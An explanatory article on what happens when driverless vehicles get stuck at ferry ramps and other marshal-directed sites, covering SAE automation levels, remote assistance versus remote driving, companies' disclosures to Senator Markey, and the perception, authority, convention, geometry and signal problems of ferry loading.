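# When an automated vehicle is stuck: whether a human must take over, in ferry loading and similar situations

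## What it means for an automated vehicle to be stuck, and who can help it

A car with nobody at the wheel reaches the foot of a ferry ramp. A worker in a reflective vest points at it, sweeps an arm to the left and beckons. No painted lane leads where the arm points, and the car stops. Nothing is about to hit it, but a line of cars is waiting behind it to board.

Automated vehicles can meet this kind of scene wherever a person directs traffic by gesture or voice, such as at ferry terminals, in fields used as car parks for a day, or at crossroads where a police officer overrides the lights. Here, "marshal" means any of these people. Human drivers mostly manage by reading the situation, but it is less settled what an automated vehicle should do. Most of the practical experience comes from driverless taxis in cities, so any conclusion about ferries drawn from it is an inference from a different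 setting.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which means everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, recognising and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not strategic choices such as where to go and when to leave. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. By that definition, reading the ferry worker's arm signals and acting on them is part of driving, so a system that steers and brakes well but cannot interpret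 those signals cannot perform the whole task at that ramp.

An ADS usually works only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which its manufacturer designed it. These can include places, weather, times of day and features of the road. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that collects parts inside a sea port and takes them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only in daytime. A domain can therefore include a port, but it covers a dockside worker waving vehicles into improvised lanes only if the manufacturer planned for that.

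When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS or a human brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot, or simply stop in its path. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't require the vehicle to leave room for others to pass, so a car that stops halfway up a ferry ramp can meet it while blocking every vehicle behind.

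A vehicle is stuck when it has stopped or is circling, is in no immediate danger of crashing, and cannot continue its trip unless someone helps or the scene changes. This can happen inside the operational design domain as well as at its edge. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and cannot find a way round them.

### Who has to respond at each level

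SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At a ferry ramp, the important difference among Levels 2 to 5 is who must respond when the system cannot continue.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the person in the seat watches the road and remains the driver. At the ferry ramp, that person drives the car themselves. At Level 3, an ADS performs the whole driving task within its domain, and the person may stop watching but has to stay ready for a "request to intervene", an alert that tells them to respond promptly. In one of SAE International's Level 3 examples, which resembles ferry loading, emergency workers are sending motorway traffic down an exit after a serious crash, the ADS issues its request, and the person drives the car past by hand.

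At Level 4 the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Anyone on board is a passenger, who may take over if the car has controls but has no duty to. A Level 5 ADS is not limited to a particular domain and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still have to stop and wait, for example in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road. A driverless taxi whose technology limits it to a mapped part of a city is not Level 5.

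So from Level 4 upwards, nobody has to respond to make the vehicle safe, but the definition does not guarantee that the trip will continue. A car that stops on the ramp and waits there for help may be working as designed. Whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for a human counts as Level 4 is disputed, but this matters mainly for the law. The levels also describe the manufacturer's design intent, so a car does not drop a level because it fails at one particular ramp. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a level.

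### Being stuck and an emergency at speed

The word "takeover" also brings to mind a very different event, in which seconds can decide whether there is a crash. Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway loses one of its radar sensors. The ADS issues a request to intervene, slows down and keeps driving while the person in the seat looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. SAE International expects the ADS to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. If the person has fallen asleep, a controlled stop in its own lane may be the vehicle's best remaining option.

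The car at the ferry ramp is already standing still, so if help takes two minutes instead of ten seconds, the main effect is a longer queue and perhaps a later departure for the ship.

Developers say they design remote help for waiting vehicles. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked several of them about the people who assist their vehicles remotely, and seven companies replied. The truck developer Aurora wrote that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional, a robotaxi developer, wrote that exchanges with remote assistants typically happen while the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, wrote that requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. These are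 the companies' own accounts of their designs, though Waymo adds that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined its remote assistance in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidance.

A car can be both stuck and in danger, for example when it has stopped in a fast lane. Waymo has built a tool for roughly this case. It lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. The risk of a crash while a stuck vehicle waits is probably much lower during ferry loading, though this is inferred from the low speeds at which vehicles board. Delay can still do harm, for example if an ambulance is in the queue.

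### Four kinds of human help

An intervention is any human help to the vehicle, from answering a question to driving it away. A takeover is an intervention in which a human starts to drive, from the seat or remotely.

| Who helps | What that person does | Who is driving |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the seat | Takes the steering wheel and pedals, if the vehicle has them | The person in the seat |
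| A remote adviser | Answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path | The ADS |
| A remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance | The remote driver |
| Someone who comes to the vehicle | Gets in and drives it away, or clears an obstacle | The visitor after getting in, otherwise the ADS |

A remote adviser's work is called remote assistance, and a remote driver's work is called remote driving. People often call both "teleoperation", but SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently. *You, Me, and the AV*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tener, Lanir and Boker from the University of Haifa, uses it for both and then separates "tele-assistance" from "tele-driving". The paper describes remote driving as very hard because the connection is delayed, and the driver cannot physically feel the car and has a poorer grasp of its surroundings. Remote assistance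 avoids some of these problems because the vehicle carries out the movements itself.

Industry guidance makes the same distinction. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes remote assistance as guidance or suggestions without direct control of the vehicle. Six of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey wrote that their remote staff do not drive. The seventh, Tesla, described remote driving as a last resort. A remote operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then cannot exceed 10 mph. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow Level 4 vehicles on fixed routes, covers both remote assistance and remote driving "under very limited conditions".

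It is not always obvious who is driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a person stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, the person releases the button and the car stops. This person is a remote driver, even without touching a wheel or pedal, because watching the path and reacting to the dog are part of the driving task. Waymo's 2 mph tool is hard to classify for the same reason, since the company does not say who watches the path while the car moves forward.

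Sending people to the vehicle is the oldest form of help, and developers still keep it as a backup. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), roadside staff sometimes have to retrieve a stopped car manually, and Motional may send field staff when remote help does not solve the problem.

The ferry worker is not in the table. SAE International's definition of a remote driver excludes anyone who merely creates conditions that the ADS senses, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign. Likewise, a ferry worker who waves an arm gives the car something to respond to but is not driving it.

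### Three meanings of "a human must take over"

The claim that a human must take over can mean that the vehicle cannot proceed without one. Tener and colleagues hold this view for vehicles with nobody at the wheel. They list bad weather that degrades the sensors, an animal in the road, a continuous line the car would have to cross, and scenes the software cannot interpret with confidence. They conclude that a remote operator has to be available. They report this as the consensus of researchers and industry, and their paper contains no measurements of how often such situations occur.

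Counting requests for help would not show how often a vehicle needs a person either, because some requests are precautions. Waymo's cars send requests even when the ADS could confidently proceed, and the company says that the ADS resolves the vast majority before an employee answers. The need for help also changes as the software changes. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how many requests remain, but they suggest that a vehicle may later handle by itself what once required a person.

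Another meaning is that calling a human is the quickest or cheapest policy, although other ways exist. Tesla, for example, allows remote driving because it lets the company move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or field employee to reach it. At a ferry, the operator might want a human on the line after a few seconds, even if the car would probably work out the worker's gesture within a minute. Whether that is sensible depends on wages, the number of vehicles that need help and the cost of holding up the ramp. Better software or a less crowded sailing could change the answer.

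Finally, the law may require a human regardless of what the software can do. Tener and colleagues point out that regulations might reserve certain actions for people even at Level 4. By contrast, the federal exemption under which the robotaxi company Zoox operates only allows remote guidance, with conditions on training and reporting. The rules are also changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The SAE levels do not determine whether the law requires a human, because SAE International imposes no requirements through them and warns that words such as "driver" may have a different legal meaning.

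### Needing an answer without needing a driver

Even when a vehicle needs human help, the human may not have to drive. In another of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because something in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Waymo describes a similar exchange about oddly arranged traffic cones, in which the human only confirms which lane the cones close. In both cases the ADS does all the driving.

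The car at the ramp may be in the same position. If it can drive up the ramp and just doesn't understand the worker's gesture, a person could intervene without taking over, by looking at the video, confirming that the worker wants this car in the left-hand lane, and leaving the rest to the ADS. The worker may also want some sign that the car has understood. Tener and colleagues describe a similar need, in which a remote operator wants to let a police officer at a broken traffic light know that a human is controlling the car.

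Advice does not help, however, if the ADS cannot make the required movement, for instance because its designers never prepared it for a steep steel ramp or a few centimetres of clearance on deck. The ADS may also not follow the advice. May Mobility, which runs automated shuttle services, told the senator in its letter that the onboard system must approve every suggestion and may reject, adjust or delay it. If the car still does not move after a person gives the right advice, someone has to drive it or take it away.

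People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what should happen at the ramp. One position is that the vehicle should call a human, because people already interpret unusual scenes well and nobody can program every situation in advance. A second is that the ADS should learn to interpret the marshal's instructions and the surroundings and resolve the situation itself, because outside help takes time and may not be available. A third is that the ferry operator should adapt the site, for example with machine-readable instructions or a separate lane, or keep driverless vehicles out until it has.

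## What loading a ferry asks of a driver

A driver receives many instructions between the ticket booth and the far shore, including the wave at the foot of the ramp. Ferry operators explain most of them in guides for passengers. With these guides, we can follow one loading from beginning to end and ask at each step which rule a programmer would try first and in which case that rule would fail.

The guides are written for human drivers. There appears to be no documented case of a driverless car boarding a public car ferry, though a small trial could have gone unreported. The claims below about automated cars are therefore inferences, and the accidents described all involved human drivers.

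### From the ticket booth to the far shore

The driver begins by joining a queue. Washington State Ferries, in *First-time riders*, asks people on most routes to be in line at the tollbooth at least 20 minutes before the sailing. The end of the queue can be hard to find. Section 46.61.735 of the Revised Code of Washington (2026) makes it an infraction to block a residential driveway while waiting for a ferry, or to move ahead of a waiting vehicle without a ferry employee's permission. A queue along a street may therefore have gaps at the driveways, and a car that pulls into one of them has jumped the queue. At BC Ferries terminals with a ticket agent, the agent assigns each vehicle a lane. Some terminals have no agent and drivers park in the first available lane, so a car programmed to wait for a lane assignment would not get past the entrance.

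Drivers next wait in a holding area. The Washington transport department's *WSF Terminal Design Manual* (2016) lists 40 lanes with room for 650 vehicles in Seattle and a single lane for four at Tahlequah. The natural rule here is to stay in the assigned lane, but staff sometimes order otherwise. In *First on, first off*, a guide for motorcyclists from the Seattle radio station KUOW, the writer recalls an order at a terminal to ride carefully up the passenger walking path because every other lane was full.

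Drivers may then wait a while with the engine off. *From Dock to Deck*, a blog post for newcomers to Washington's ferries, advises them to be back in their seats when the lane begins to move. "Start when the vehicle ahead moves" is a reasonable rule for this step, but it fails if the vehicle ahead has broken down. WSDOT warns that one breakdown can hold up a whole lane, and gives this as one reason against lanes of more than 20 vehicles. If staff wave the cars behind around the broken-down vehicle, an automated car has to leave its lane even though the vehicle ahead has not moved.

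Staff don't release vehicles strictly in order of arrival either. Washington normally loads ferries first come, first served, but the law makes exceptions. Washington State Register's *WSR 12-10-034* (2012) puts ambulances first, including those returning from a non-emergency call, so a car can't rely on flashing lights to tell which vehicles go first. Police and fire vehicles, school vehicles, buses, shared rides and mail vans also get priority.

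Other exceptions come from the ship. Vehicles over 7.5 feet tall need deck space with more headroom, so staff often hold them in separate lanes. Marine Atlantic says in *Vessel Loading* that it finalises a loading plan before each crossing and that, for safety and stability, vehicles might not board in order of arrival. Destination matters where a ship calls at several islands. At Shaw Island, most of the space on each ship is for cars from other terminals, and cars for the next stop presumably have to stand where they can get off first. BC Ferries may also ask a vehicle with very low ground clearance to wait for a later sailing when the tide is extremely high or low.

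Programming an automated car to follow the vehicle ahead would not always get it to the right deck. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine Investigation Report M92W1057* describes a loading at Departure Bay, British Columbia, in August 1992. A ship's officer asked for six more vehicles to fill the upper deck, and a worker known as the splitter took six from the main holding area and sent them to a separate ramp. A seventh car that followed the sixth would have gone to the wrong deck.

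That loading ended in a fatal accident on the ramp. At the end of the ramp was an apron, a hinged steel section that must rest on the ship's deck to carry a vehicle. A seaman rearranging vehicles on the upper deck directed a van carrying six people to stop, and it stopped on the apron. Meanwhile, the operator in the control tower had cleared the ferry to leave on condition that the upper ramp operator agreed. The lower ramp operator did not remember any such condition and passed on an "all clear". The ferry sailed, the apron lost its support, and the van fell into the water, killing three of its occupants.

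A programmer would almost certainly write the rules "stop when a marshal signals stop" and "stop when unsure". Either rule could have put an automated car where the van was. The ferry corporation has since prohibited stopping on an apron. That is a better rule to program, but to follow it the car has to recognise the apron and wait on the shore side until there is room on deck. A stuck vehicle at a ferry is not always safe when stopped. The van's driver was human and followed the signal, so the accident doesn't show that people handle the ramp better.

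On deck, a worker points out where to go. A rule such as "find the person in the reflective vest and follow the gesture" fails when one worker beckons and another, who has just seen a passenger step out between the lanes, raises a palm, because the car has to choose between two valid gestures. It also fails when the worker looks past the first car and beckons the second, if the first car responds. Human drivers misread gestures too. In CHIRP's *RoRo crewmember hit by vehicle while unloading*, a case from a confidential reporting programme, a ramp operator gave a thumbs-up about a freshwater hose. A freight driver misinterpreted it and knocked over a crew member who was standing in the vehicle's blind spot.

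The deckhand may also direct a car across a painted line or tell it to reverse. WSDOT's manual requires trucks to back aboard at certain terminals. A traveller in *Visiting Orkney with a caravan* describes reversing a caravan up a narrow ramp, and then choosing a different ferry for the journey home. A car whose software prevents it from crossing a solid line, or lets it reverse only into parking spaces, could not comply.

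The usual rule for stopping behind another vehicle is to leave a comfortable gap, but ferry crews want to fill the deck. Valley Driving School, in British Columbia, tells learners that no fixed distance applies as long as passengers can walk through and drivers follow the crew's directions. A stored plan of the deck would help, but the car's map may omit the deck or show the wrong ship's. San Juan County explains in *Info for First Time Riders* that when a ferry goes out of service, its replacement takes the same route number. A car that chose its deck plan by route number would then use the plan of the ship that had been replaced.

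Once the car has stopped, it should apply the parking brake and switch off. NorthLink Ferries, in *Notice to Vehicle Drivers*, also asks drivers to disable the alarm, because the ship's motion may set it off. An automated car that treats unexpected movement as a theft or a collision might react similarly when the ship rolls. Under *MGN 418*, an older British shipping notice, the crew should ensure that every vehicle's parking brake is on. They need another way to check this if the car has no brake lever and no driver to ask.

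The programmer might reuse the holding-lane rule for unloading. Marine Atlantic, in *Commercial Driver Information*, allows truck drivers to start their engines either on instruction or when the vehicle ahead begins to move. CalMac, in *I've never driven a vehicle on to a ferry before*, tells drivers on its Scottish routes not to start their engines until staff tell them to move off. Movement ahead is therefore a sufficient cue on Marine Atlantic's ships but not on CalMac's. CalMac's reason is to avoid fumes, so an electric car that switched on early would do little harm, but it would still need permission to drive.

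### Five kinds of difficulty

These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The first kind is perception, which covers noticing what is there and working out what a signal means and who it is for. The gap in the queue, the apron and the thumbs-up are all examples. Cameras alone may not be enough, because CalMac asks drivers to turn off the radio and open a window so they can hear the staff. In freight loading, the marshal may use hand, whistle or radio signals, according to the *Clipper Pennant Interim Report* from MAIB, the British agency that investigates accidents at sea.

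The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a harder example in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. Several empty cars block a junction, and a police officer arrives to clear it. With human drivers, the officer can point out in a few seconds who goes first, second and third. Brooks was "pretty sure" that no deep learning network of the time could interpret such a sequence. He wrote when the best-known Waymo car was still a prototype without a steering wheel, so this is weak evidence about current software. The example still describes the task well, because the car has to remember its place in a series of gestures, most of which concern other vehicles.

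An ADS can also have an advantage over a human driver in perception. In the Nautical Institute's *Ro-ro loading fatality*, a tractor driver lost sight of the crew member directing him and kept reversing, as drivers at that port routinely did. An ADS could stop every time it lost sight of the crew member, if its sensors covered that side of the vehicle, and it would not adopt the drivers' habit of continuing unless someone trained it to.

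A driver has to know whose directions to obey. Under the Government of British Columbia's *British Columbia Ferry Regulation* (1999), a driver must follow employees' directions about the use of the terminal or ferry. Those directions override signs that show vehicles which way to go, and they can permit an otherwise prohibited U-turn. An employee can therefore lawfully tell a driver to go against a painted arrow. The regulation gives no such power to a passenger in a yellow jacket, so a car could not rely on a reflective vest alone to identify who has authority. The regulation also does not rank one deckhand above another, so it would not settle the case of the two workers who give different signals.

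The duty to obey also has limits. Marine Atlantic tells truck drivers to stop and speak with the employee, or ask for a supervisor, if a direction seems unsafe. Washington State Ferries, in *Safety & security*, offers the crew's help with manoeuvring but holds each driver responsible for the result. A car with nobody inside can stay stopped, but it needs a voice link or some other way to give the crew the reason.

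Some difficulties arise because the right action depends on local custom. CalMac asks drivers to turn their headlights on, while Wightlink, on the Isle of Wight route, asks them to turn headlights off when boarding. On Marine Atlantic's ships, according to its page *Loading and unloading*, a driver who needs a space near the lift turns on the hazard lights while boarding. If an automated car flashed its hazard lights because it could not work out what to do, the crew could think it needed one of those spaces. MarineLink reported that after the accident with the reversing tractor, MAIB found no common standard for vehicle decks in the ferry industry. A programmer can enter conventions like the headlight rule one operator at a time, provided that someone collects them and keeps them up to date, but unwritten customs are harder to program.

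Geometry affects whether the vehicle can make the movement at all. WSDOT's minimum width for an ordinary holding lane is 9 feet. The ramp's slope changes with the tide, and Washington State Ferries warns drivers of large vehicles about this in *Commercial and oversized vehicles on ferries*. A car could interpret every gesture correctly and still be unable to reverse up a steep ramp between two rails, whatever advice it received.

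The last difficulty is that a steel hull can block radio and satellite signals. BC Ferries describes a closed vehicle deck as closed at both ends, with limited openings at the sides. Satellite positioning works best with a clear view of the sky, and steel weakens mobile signals, so a car on such a deck may lose both its position and its connection to remote staff. How much it loses will depend on the ship. Washington State Ferries offers no public Wi-Fi on board or at its terminals, so the car could not use that instead. The loss matters most at the start of unloading, when the crew wants the car to move but it may be unable to reach a remote person whose permission it needs. Passengers cannot always help during the crossing, because Canadian rules bar them from staying in a vehicle on a closed lower deck while the ship is under way, but those travelling with the car can normally return before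 unloading.

### A field, a border queue and a one-lane bridge

The same sorting works away from the water. The entries in this table are illustrations, not findings from trials.

| Difficulty | Field used as a car park | Border queue | One-lane bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Parked cars and wheel ruts show the rows | An officer points to one of several booths | An oncoming driver slows or flashes the headlights |
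| Authority | The marshal may be a volunteer | The officer has legal powers | Often nobody is in charge |
| Social convention | Drivers fill each row in turn | Drivers merge when a new booth opens | Drivers take turns, sometimes in groups |
| Geometry | Mud, slopes and potholes | Narrow lanes and inspection bays | No room to pass, so one car may have to back up |
| Lost signal | A crowd may overload the mobile network | The car may switch to a foreign network | Coverage may be poor in a remote valley |

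The field is the closest match to a ferry deck, because a marshal decides where each car goes and there may be no lines on the ground. Brooks describes a similar place, the lot where his local towing company leaves cars. It is muddy and full of large potholes, the cars stand at all angles, and there are no marked lanes or spaces. A car in an open field should at least be able to get a satellite position, unlike one on a ferry deck.

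Documents and inspection may be much of the problem at a border, and ferry terminals have a milder version of it. In British Columbia, an employee may ask a driver to hand over the licence and permits for the driver, the vehicle or its cargo, and a car on its own cannot hand these over.

The one-lane bridge has no marshal, so better gesture recognition would help only with signals from other drivers. Most of the difficulty is in following the convention for taking turns. A car that always gives way may wait as long as traffic keeps coming, while one that never gives way may meet another vehicle in the middle. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, lists turn-taking at a one-lane bridge and interpreting ambiguous hand gestures among the tasks a remote assistant might perform. His list doesn't show how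 often companies need remote staff for these tasks.

### An early argument about ferries

Owners of electric cars have argued about some of these cases on the Tesla Motors Club forum. In an undated thread, a user called Ulmo admitted to having seen cars on a ferry only in foreign videos, but considered loading "just another AI problem" that would be easy to solve once developers could give a learning system access to a ferry. The thread also contains the argument that boarding is not a driving task that a Level 5 car must master, since the ferry transports the car. These posts are useful examples of the argument, but not evidence of what any vehicle can do.

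The claim about learning is plausible for some of the perception problems, such as recognising a beckoning arm. It is much weaker for authority and lost signals, because more video of deckhands would not give a car a connection inside the hull or help it work out which of two employees is in charge. The other argument is right about the crossing, when the car stands still, but wrong about boarding and leaving, when someone or something has to steer, brake and respond to people on foot. British Columbia's regulation also applies the province's Motor Vehicle Act to vehicles at terminals and on ferries.

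A separate thread, *I don't expect any automated driving system to actually reach full level 5*, concerns the field used as a car park. One participant argued that a Level 5 car, or even a Level 4 car without controls for a driver, would have to follow the marshals' spoken instructions or hand signals and park where they wanted. At least part of the thread dates from late 2023 or later, since it mentions that the robotaxi company Cruise was already off the roads.

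That is a fair demand on a Level 5 car but not on every Level 4 car, whose operational design domain may exclude fields and ferries. A car without a steering wheel is still a practical problem if it ends up in such a place by mistake, because nobody there can get in and drive it out.

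## The case for calling a human instead of programming every situation

A developer could write a rule for each step of loading a ferry, find the cases where the rules fail, and add more rules for those. A much shorter program would stop the car and send a request to a person when the ADS cannot work out what to do. All seven companies that answered Senator Markey keep staff ready for such requests.

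The argument for calling a human is based on three premises: unusual situations are too many and varied to specify in advance, people understand most of them at a glance, and a stopped car can usually wait a while for an answer. If all three are true, asking a person will often take less work than programming the software to cope alone.

### Why nobody can list every situation

In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, a talk on robotaxis, Koopman (2026) calls it "impracticable to solve them all", referring to edge cases. He defines an edge case as anything the software's training covered too thinly, however ordinary it looks to a person. A beckoning ferry worker is a familiar sight to an island commuter, but would be an edge case for an ADS that had learned only from city streets.

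More data helps, but slowly, because road traffic contains a huge number of events that are each too rare to turn up in the training data but together are common enough to matter. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls this a heavy tail and compares it to a lottery. Someone who records the results of a million Powerball tickets will probably not see a single million-dollar prize.

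Familiar things can also combine in new ways. In one of his examples, a person stands at a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding up the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any adequate training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they relate to each other.

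If a developer described ferry loading by only six features, such as who is signalling and where the car ahead has gone, and allowed five values for each, there would be 15,625 combinations. The developer would not have to program a separate response for each one, because most combinations call for the same few responses. For example, a system that has learned what a beckoning arm means does not need to be trained again for each colour of vest a worker might wear.

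Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, argues that driving situations are effectively infinite, so a company that waited until its cars could handle all of them would wait forever, while people kept dying in crashes that automated vehicles could have prevented. This is a good argument for having some kind of fallback, but it doesn't settle whether the software should handle a particular situation, such as ferry loading. Koopman thinks robotaxi companies don't yet cover enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, and that doing so is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He also warns that retraining does not always fix a known fault, and cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

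Developers have used the argument for years to justify launching early. Voyage, a company that tested slow self-driving cars in retirement communities, calculated that a car able to handle 99% of situations would still be stuck for eight minutes in a 12-hour day. One percent of 12 hours is a little over seven minutes, and the calculation treats a share of situations as a share of time, although one difficult situation could hold a car for an hour. Voyage's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because even a car that handled 99.99% of situations would meet some it couldn't handle. The company therefore built a system for remote staff instead of waiting for better software.

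### What a person can see, and how long a car can wait

People seem to be good at handling situations they have never met before. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) quotes Koopman on their "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty". He gives the example of a time he was driving, saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something seemed wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog.

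Koopman had watched the scene develop from inside the car, but a remote assistant joins partway through. He points out that the assistant may need to know what happened before the request, for example whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. At a ferry, what a deckhand's wave means may depend on what the ticket agent said twenty minutes earlier. A person can probably recognise an empty bag at a glance, but may need longer to work out which of two lanes the deckhand means.

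The argument also assumes that the car can wait. Koopman writes in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that every useful AI that controls a physical machine will occasionally get stuck. He says it should then stay in a safe state until a person resolves the problem, and he does not regard this as a failure of the technology. Miller similarly points out that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and delivery drivers call their companies about loading zones, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. Unlike a stuck automated car, though, a taxi driver waiting for the dispatcher can still move the taxi when somebody behind needs to get past.

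### One request, step by step

The companies describe requests for help in broadly similar terms. None of their examples involves a ferry, but at the foot of the ramp a request might go like this:

1. The ADS detects its own doubt. It has registered the ferry worker's moving arm, but can interpret the gesture in two ways that lead to different lanes.
2. The car slows or stops. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes cars that come to a safe stop when the software is unsure, whereas a Waymo car may continue driving while the request is open.
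3. The car sends live video with a question or a proposed plan. Waymo's requests are mostly questions. Motional's software generates several possible manoeuvres and asks a person to check the choice. Zoox gives its staff access to what the car sees and hears, and to what the ADS intends to do.
4. The company's software matches the request with an agent. At Waymo, the agent must be free and must hold a certificate for that type of request.
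5. The agent looks at the scene and answers. Waymo lets agents rewind the video, which at a ferry could show whether the worker had pointed at this car or the one in front. The answer might be a single word, a choice of lane, or a path drawn on the screen.
6. The ADS checks the answer against the scene as it is now. In one of Waymo's examples, it delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter the path. At the ramp, it might wait for a foot passenger.
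7. The car moves, or the ADS refuses and the agent tries something else. If nothing works, the company may have to send someone to the car.

Waymo gives the average time from request to advice as a matter of seconds.

Koopman lists five conditions for such help to be safe. The AI must detect the edge case and reduce the risk, the call must get through, a skilled assistant must be free, the assistant must understand the situation, and the assistant must either have the authority to act or pass the problem to someone who has it. Because all five conditions must be met, the whole process is less reliable than any single part. If each part worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about 95% of the time.

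Koopman considers it a huge technical challenge for an ADS to detect that it needs help, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it has not learned to handle. If the ADS confidently mistakes the ferry worker for a pedestrian waving to a friend, it sends no request, and the assistants cannot help, however good they are.

The final check by the ADS has limits too. The ADS can detect a person in its path, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation of a gesture it needed help to interpret. If an agent says that the worker is waving this car forward when the worker means the one behind it, and the ramp is clear, the ADS will probably accept the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that requests help determining whether a traffic light is red. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, casts doubt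 on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

### The safety burden on assistants

Koopman supports remote assistance and expects it to stay, but he objects to the industry's claim that the people who provide it have no safety role. He argues that anyone whose answer affects how the vehicle behaves is involved in its safety. He also thinks the popular comparison with phoning a friend is flawed, because a machine, unlike a person who asks a friend for advice, cannot be accountable for what happens next.

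In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman divides remote assistants' work into six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. Each role has its own safety duties. For example, a supervisor must step in when necessary, and a person on standby must be sober and available. A decider helps decide what the vehicle does. An assistant who tells a car which lane the ferry worker means would be a decider, even though the ADS does all the steering. If the assistant is wrong, the car may drive towards people who expect it to go somewhere else.

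If assistants only give hints, a company can hire them cheaply and train them briefly. Calling a human becomes more expensive if the assistants' answers can cause a crash, because the company then has to pay for good training, a good view of the scene, enough time to understand it, and enough staff that nobody has to hurry. Koopman expects companies to feel pressure to use cheap call centres instead. Any comparison between asking and programming should therefore use the cost of an assistant who can do the job safely.

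### What remote staff can do at each company

The letters to Senator Markey, from Interiano at Aurora and from representatives of the other six companies, describe what remote staff may do.

| Company | What remote staff can give the vehicle | Can they drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers, a choice of lane or a suggested path | No, though a special tool can prompt a stopped car to creep forward |
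| Zoox | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | No |
| Motional | Approval of the car's plan, or a different path | No |
| Aurora | Information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Approval or suggestion of choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Advice, a changed path, a new waypoint, or a short nudge forward or back | Yes, as a last resort and at low speed |

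Tesla sets limits of 2 mph for taking control and 10 mph for driving, and another passage in its letter requires the car to be stationary at the start. The car also checks the connection quality before it accepts a command. Waymo's tool for creeping at 2 mph to clear a fast lane had not been used outside training as of February 2026.

When a deckhand signals "forward, left, stop", a remote assistant who understands the gestures can turn "forward" and "left" into a path for the car. But "stop" depends on timing, because the deckhand raises a palm when the car is in the right place, and the car has to react then.

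A car covers about 0.9 metres every second at 2 mph, and about 4.5 metres at 10 mph. When a deckhand raises a palm, the assistant has to notice the signal and the command has to reach the car before it brakes. If that takes one second, even a car moving at 2 mph may use up the gap the deckhand wanted to leave. The car's own sensors should stop it before it hits anything, but not necessarily where the deckhand asked.

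Tesla's design comes closest to direct control by the deckhand's signals, since a remote driver could watch the deckhand, steer left and brake. A speed of 10 mph is probably fast enough for a vehicle deck, and the short nudge would be useful when the deckhand wants the car another half metre forward. But Tesla allows remote driving only after its staff have tried everything else, so the deckhand might have to wait. A poor connection inside the hull could also prevent remote driving.

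Waymo and Zoox could probably follow a deckhand's "forward" and "left" with a suggested path, if the ADS can drive on the ramp and deck. Zoox's staff might also find it useful to hear the deckhand shout or blow a whistle. Waymo's creeping tool moves a car slowly at a set steering angle, which seems to suit ferry loading. But Waymo built it for the edge of a fast road and describes only forward movement, so it would not help a car that has to reverse aboard.

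Motional writes that its cars will not accept a manoeuvre that breaks driving rules, such as cutting across a parking lot. If a deckhand directs the car over a painted line, the car could therefore reject the manoeuvre even if the remote agent understands and agrees. May Mobility's design may suit this case better, because its staff can approve choices outside the car's usual behaviour. Koopman counts deciding when a vehicle may break a normal traffic rule among the possible tasks of a remote assistant. May Mobility seems to give that decision to its staff, while Motional seems to leave it to the car.

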